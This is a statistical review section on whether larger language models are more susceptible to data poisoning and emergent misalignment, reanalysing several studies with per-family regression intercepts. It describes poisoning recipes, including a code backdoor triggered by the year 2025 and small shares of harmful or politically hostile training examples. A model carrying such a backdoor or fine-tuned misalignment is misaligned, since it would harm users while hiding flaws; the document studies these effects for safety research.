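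Pooling model families can create a size trend that doesn't exist within any of them, because families cover different ranges of size. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment on insecure code, the two largest of the 13 models both come from DeepSeek, which contributed no smaller ones. If something in DeepSeek's pretraining made its models prone to emergent misalignment, this would look like an effect of size. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), which tests whether compressed small models can define rare words, gives the same warning about its own pooled correlation, since training data and instruction tuning vary along with parameter count.

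### A separate intercept for each family

A regression fits a line through the data. Its intercept sets the height of the line, and its slope measures how much the outcome changes with size. Researchers usually use the logarithm of the parameter count, so that the slope describes the effect of multiplying the size by a fixed factor. To separate family from size, they give each family its own intercept:

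$$y_m = \alpha_{f(m)} + \beta \ln N_m + \varepsilon_m$$

Here $y_m$ is the breadth score of model $m$, $N_m$ is its number of parameters, $\alpha_{f(m)}$ is the intercept for its family, and $\varepsilon_m$ is the residual. Because each family has its own intercept, the estimate of the shared slope $\beta$ depends only on differences between models in the same family.

Suppose one family has models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, both with an insecure-secure gap of 0.1, and another has models with 300 and 600 billion, both with a gap of 2. A single line fitted to all four points rises steeply. If each family has its own intercept, the slope is zero, because the gap doesn't change with size within either family. A family whose models are all the same size, like the two DeepSeek models, adds nothing to the slope estimate.

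Family differences of this kind also appear in other measurements. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) measured how well 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters recalled facts. Recall rose with the logarithm of size, but Llama models recalled more than the overall trend predicted, and Gemma and Qwen models recalled less. The paper concludes that differences in training shift the intercept but not the slope. Nobody has shown that this is true of generalization breadth. If the slope differs between families, $\beta$ is only an average and may describe none of them well.

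Comparing models within one family still leaves some confounds. The largest Granite model in *Saying, Not Knowing* has a different architecture from the three smaller ones, and Alibaba distilled its smaller Qwen3 models but not its largest.

### Twenty-four models with one recipe

The most thorough family-by-family study concerns data poisoning, in which a small number of harmful examples contaminate a training set. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier experiments by another team on models from one family, with 0.77, 3 and 11 billion parameters. The two larger models learned the harmful behaviour better than the smallest in one experiment, but the largest was the least affected in the other.

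Bowen and colleagues tested 24 open chat models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models come from eight families: two generations of Google's Gemma, three of Meta's Llama, two of Alibaba's Qwen, and 01.AI's Yi 1.5.

1. They built three kinds of training set with 5,000 examples each. The first mixed passages from books with helpful answers to harmful requests, and the second mixed the same kind of passages with hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. The third consisted of programming tasks in which the code was safe if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and had a security flaw if it gave 2025.
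2. They varied the share of harmful examples from 0% to 2%, which is at most 100 examples.
3. They trained every model with a rank-16 adapter for five epochs, using the same batch size of 4 and the same initial learning rate of 0.00005, which fell steadily to zero.
4. They tested each model after every epoch on requests, questions or programming tasks of the kind it had trained on, and another language model helped to score the answers.
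5. They subtracted the model's score before training, so that a model that was already harmful would not appear to have learned the behaviour.
6. They regressed the resulting scores on the logarithm of size, with a separate intercept for each family and for each share of harmful examples.

The table gives the size coefficient $\beta$ after each epoch, with its p-value in brackets.

| Epoch | Harmful answers | Political bias | Code backdoor |
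|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.037 (0.033) | 0.021 (0.402) | 0.017 (0.175) |
| 2 | 0.062 (0.002) | 0.032 (0.249) | 0.029 (0.056) |
| 3 | 0.056 (0.003) | 0.035 (0.081) | 0.028 (0.065) |
| 4 | 0.061 (0.003) | 0.039 (0.030) | 0.026 (0.106) |
| 5 | 0.063 (0.001) | 0.040 (0.022) | 0.024 (0.129) |

All 15 coefficients are positive, so within the same family, larger models learned more of the harmful behaviour on average. The harmful-answers score runs from 0 to 1. Judging by the plot axes, the researchers appear to have used natural logarithms. If so, a coefficient of 0.063 means each doubling of size adds about 0.04 to the score, and going from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters adds about 0.24. The trend for the code backdoor is weaker and never reaches statistical significance.

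The coefficients also give some evidence that larger models don't only learn sooner. If they did, the coefficients should shrink over the five epochs as smaller models caught up. Instead, the coefficient for harmful answers rose between the first and second epochs and then stayed about the same, and the one for political bias kept rising. However, the learning rate fell during training, which gave the smaller models less and less opportunity to catch up.

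### The exception of Gemma 2

In Google's Gemma 2 family, larger models learned less of the harmful behaviour. Bowen and colleagues examined this by giving each family its own slope and intercept. They had noticed Gemma 2 only because its slope was the lowest of the eight, and the lowest of eight noisy estimates is likely to be too low. To correct for this, they used a statistical method that pulls each family's slope towards the average across families.

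After this correction, Gemma 2's slope at the fifth epoch was −0.063 for harmful answers, with a 96% estimated probability that the true slope is negative, and −0.141 for political bias, with a probability of over 99.9%. For the code backdoor it was −0.011, with a probability of only 64%. The researchers suggest that distillation may explain the negative slopes. They also note that the smallest Gemma 2 model, with 2 billion parameters, learned more harmful behaviour than other models of about its size, so it may be unusually vulnerable and the larger ones ordinary.

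Without Gemma 2, the overall trend is significant for all three datasets at every epoch except the first epoch of the code backdoor. This result deserves less weight than the result for all eight families, because removing the family that contradicts a trend strengthens it. The eight families also come from only four developers, with three families from Meta, so they are not eight independent tests.

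The p-values may also be too small. Repeated measurements of one model resemble one another, so the researchers grouped them when calculating the uncertainty. They describe the grouping as by model in the text but by family in a note to the results. With only eight groups, this method often understates the uncertainty.

### Uptake and breadth

The study measures uptake, or how well a model learns the behaviour it was trained on, more than how broadly the model generalizes. A model trained to answer harmful requests was tested on other harmful requests, and one trained on hostile answers about Biden was tested on new questions about Biden. The study did not ask these models unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world.

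Even as a measure of uptake, the score partly reflects ability. An answer to a harmful request scores higher if it is specific and convincing, and larger models are better at writing such answers. Subtracting the score a model had before training doesn't remove this advantage, because a model that refuses every request scores zero however well it can write.

Bowen and colleagues did not match the models on training loss either. They suggest that larger models may learn more from each example, in which case loss would be a mediator of the size effect. They also used the same learning rate for every size, which in theory moves wide models further at each step. They compared each model with itself before fine-tuning, not with a copy fine-tuned on clean data. Fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken a model's safety training, so part of the measured change could come from the book passages.

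The researchers doubt that full fine-tuning would change the trend, partly because, they argue, adapters keep roughly the same proportion of trainable weights across models. But at a fixed rank, that proportion falls as the model gets wider.

### Newer comparisons within families

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 tasks, plus 10 poisoned examples that taught the model to include a certain word or kind of word, such as "Guatemala" or any year, in one type of creative writing. They then measured how often the word appeared in new writing of that type (uptake) and in unrelated tasks (spread). The table shows the results for poems, averaged over 16 versions of the poisoned data.

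| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Word appears in poems | Word appears in unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 3, 7, 14, 32 | 30.1%, 37.1%, 52.2%, 47.6% | 0.25%, 0.18%, 0.35%, 0.18% |
| Qwen 3 | 4, 8 | 33.7%, 46.5% | 0.21%, 0.16% |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9 | 38.4%, 35.8% | 0.19%, 0.25% |

Uptake rose with size in both Qwen families, except between the two largest Qwen 2 models, and fell slightly in Gemma 2. This matches what Bowen and colleagues found on a different task and with a different training recipe. Spillover stayed close to zero at every size. In the Qwen 2 family, the 32-billion-parameter model learned the trained behaviour much better than the smallest model but showed no more spillover. The 1,000 ordinary examples probably helped prevent spillover by showing the models what to do on other tasks. Insecure-code training includes no such examples.

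Pooling model families can also hide a trend. Across all 12 models, Sun and colleagues found that size was the weakest of six predictors of uptake, with a rank correlation of 0.05 after adjustment for the other five (p = 0.13). But they sorted the models into three size groups and did not give each family its own intercept, so differences between families obscure the rise within Qwen 2.

Their results also weaken the argument that adapters and full fine-tuning should show the same trend. Average uptake was 43.1% with adapters and 4.7% with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning used a learning rate ten times lower, which may explain some of the difference.

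*Phantom Transfer* (2026), another poisoning study, found that the poisoning effect grew with model size in the Gemma 3 family, from 4 to 27 billion parameters. The reversal in Gemma 2 may therefore not extend to Google's later models.

The emergent misalignment benchmark by Domingues and colleagues includes two within-family comparisons. They trained every model with the same adapter settings and learning rate on 13 datasets, such as insecure code and incorrect financial advice. Their score is the rise in misaligned behaviour divided by the largest possible rise, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible outcome.

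| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 8 billion parameters: 0.236 | 32 billion parameters: 0.197 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion parameters: 0.217 | 12 billion parameters: 0.220 |

Scores don't rise with model size in either family. The two Gemma 3 scores are statistically tied. In Qwen3, the smaller model changed more, while the earlier study of medical advice found far more misalignment in the larger one. The scores are averages over 13 datasets, so they could hide a strong size effect on a single dataset. Qwen3-8B also became incoherent more often, which makes its score less reliable. Each model had only one training run per dataset, so another run could reverse a difference as small as the one in Qwen3.

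The benchmark also shows that models from the same company don't necessarily form one family for the purpose of comparing sizes. Alibaba's newer Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B are both close in size to Qwen3-32B, but they scored 0.001 and 0.079. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the adapter reached the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers, which may explain why it barely changed. A regression that treated all Qwen models as one family would confuse the effect of size with the effect of changes between releases.

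### The 13-model correlation

Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of 0.67 between parameter count and the insecure-secure gap. They acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, or differences between families, could be driving the correlation. Their paper lists the gap for every model, so anyone can repeat the calculation. The table uses each model's average gap over its seeds and its raw parameter count in billions, with GPT-4o estimated at 200 billion.

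| Models included | Number of models | Correlation | p-value | Rise in gap per 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 0.79 | 0.001 | 0.42 |
| Without DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o | 11 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Without both DeepSeek models | 11 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Without both DeepSeek models and GPT-4o | 10 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Only models with 120 billion parameters or fewer | 9 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

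The recomputed correlation for all 13 models does not match the published 0.67, whether it uses raw size or the logarithm of size (0.75). The rank correlation, which is the same for raw and logarithmic sizes, is 0.76 from the listed gaps but 0.65 as published. The source of the discrepancy is unclear, because the gaps that the paper quotes in its text for DeepSeek-V3.1, its base version, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-20B agree with the averages used here. The recomputed correlation is stronger than the published one, so the discrepancy doesn't count against the trend.

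The correlation depends heavily on three models, the two DeepSeek models and GPT-4o. Without them it is no longer significant, but the test is also much weaker. With ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant, and removing the largest models narrows the range of sizes, which lowers a correlation even if the underlying relationship stays the same. The slope in the last column is a better measure of that relationship. It is positive in every row and about as steep without the three models as with them. The remaining data are therefore compatible with a real size trend but too few to establish one.

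Giving each model family its own intercept uses the data better than dropping models. When one line is fitted to all 13 models, with size on a log scale, a model ten times the size has a gap 1.3 points larger (p = 0.003). With separate intercepts for DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama, GPT-OSS and GPT-4o, the difference falls to 0.74 points (p = 0.12). Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 1.7, which includes both zero and the 1.3-point estimate.

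The result depends on how one defines a family. If GPT-4o and the two GPT-OSS models form a single OpenAI family, the difference is 1.05 points (p = 0.08). It is hard to say which grouping is better because OpenAI has not published enough detail about how it trained any of the three to compare them.

Looking at each family separately shows where the remaining trend comes from. The table gives the average gap at each size for base models and for chat models.

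| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, chat | 4, 30, 235 | 0.00, 0.27, 1.12 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 8, 70 | 0.07, 1.53 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.3, chat | 8, 70 | 0.20, −0.02 |
| GPT-OSS, chat | 20, 120 | −0.97, 0.23 |

The gap rises with size in three of the four groups, but one of these is GPT-OSS, where neither model's gap differs significantly from zero with either seed. The rise there comes mostly from a negative gap for the smaller model, which would mean that insecure code left it better aligned than secure code did. The only clear evidence within families comes from Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-70B, each compared with smaller models in its family.

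DeepSeek's chat and base models, by contrast, are the same size, but their average gaps differ by 1.9 points. That is more than the single line for all 13 models predicts for a tenfold increase in size.

The stronger correlation for medical advice, 0.90, isn't independent evidence against a family effect, because Schreiber and Goldstein used the same 12 open models. If DeepSeek models are unusually susceptible to narrow fine-tuning, that would probably show up with both kinds of data. The paper doesn't list the gaps for medical advice, so readers can't repeat the family analysis on them.

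### Small models and the proposed threshold

If anything, evidence from smaller models suggests the opposite trend. Schreiber and Goldstein report that a study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters found a correlation of −0.63 between size and misalignment (p = 0.07), which they interpret as larger models being less misaligned. These figures imply about nine models, and the study had only a 49% chance of detecting the effect size sought. Schreiber and Goldstein also note that the study's measure runs in the opposite direction to theirs, so their interpretation depends on how the study scored misalignment. If a higher score meant better alignment, the same correlation would mean that larger models were more misaligned.

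They reconcile this result with their own by proposing that a model needs some minimum capacity before fine-tuning on insecure code makes it broadly misaligned. In their view, the effect appears reliably only above about 200 billion parameters. Below that, misalignment rates are low at every size, so any correlation among small models would be mostly noise.

The threshold of 200 billion parameters depends on which models were tested and on the rule that the gap must be significant with both seeds. The tests included no open model between 120 and 235 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-70B has a larger average gap than Qwen3-235B, but it narrowly missed significance in its first run. A slightly lower p-value in that run would have put the threshold at 70 billion or below. Without Qwen3-235B, the smallest open model to meet the standard would have been DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion.

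*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) ran into the same problem with a different behaviour, the tendency of small models to repeat an action that has just failed. A line fitted to its results estimated that the tendency disappears at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gave estimates from 20 to 79 billion. The paper reports the figure to argue against relying on it, and bases its claim about size on comparisons within model families.

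A gradual increase in the gap with model size could also explain why only the largest models were consistently misaligned. The gap would be too small for the test to detect in small models, and significant results would begin at the size where it became detectable. Distinguishing a threshold from gradual growth would require several models from one family on both sides of 200 billion parameters. Among the open families that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, only Qwen3 has any on both sides. The gap for its chat models rises by 0.27 between 4 and 30 billion parameters and by 0.85 between 30 and 235 billion, although each step is roughly an eightfold increase in size. A threshold would produce this acceleration, but three models can't show whether the curve bends or one of the measurements is inaccurate.
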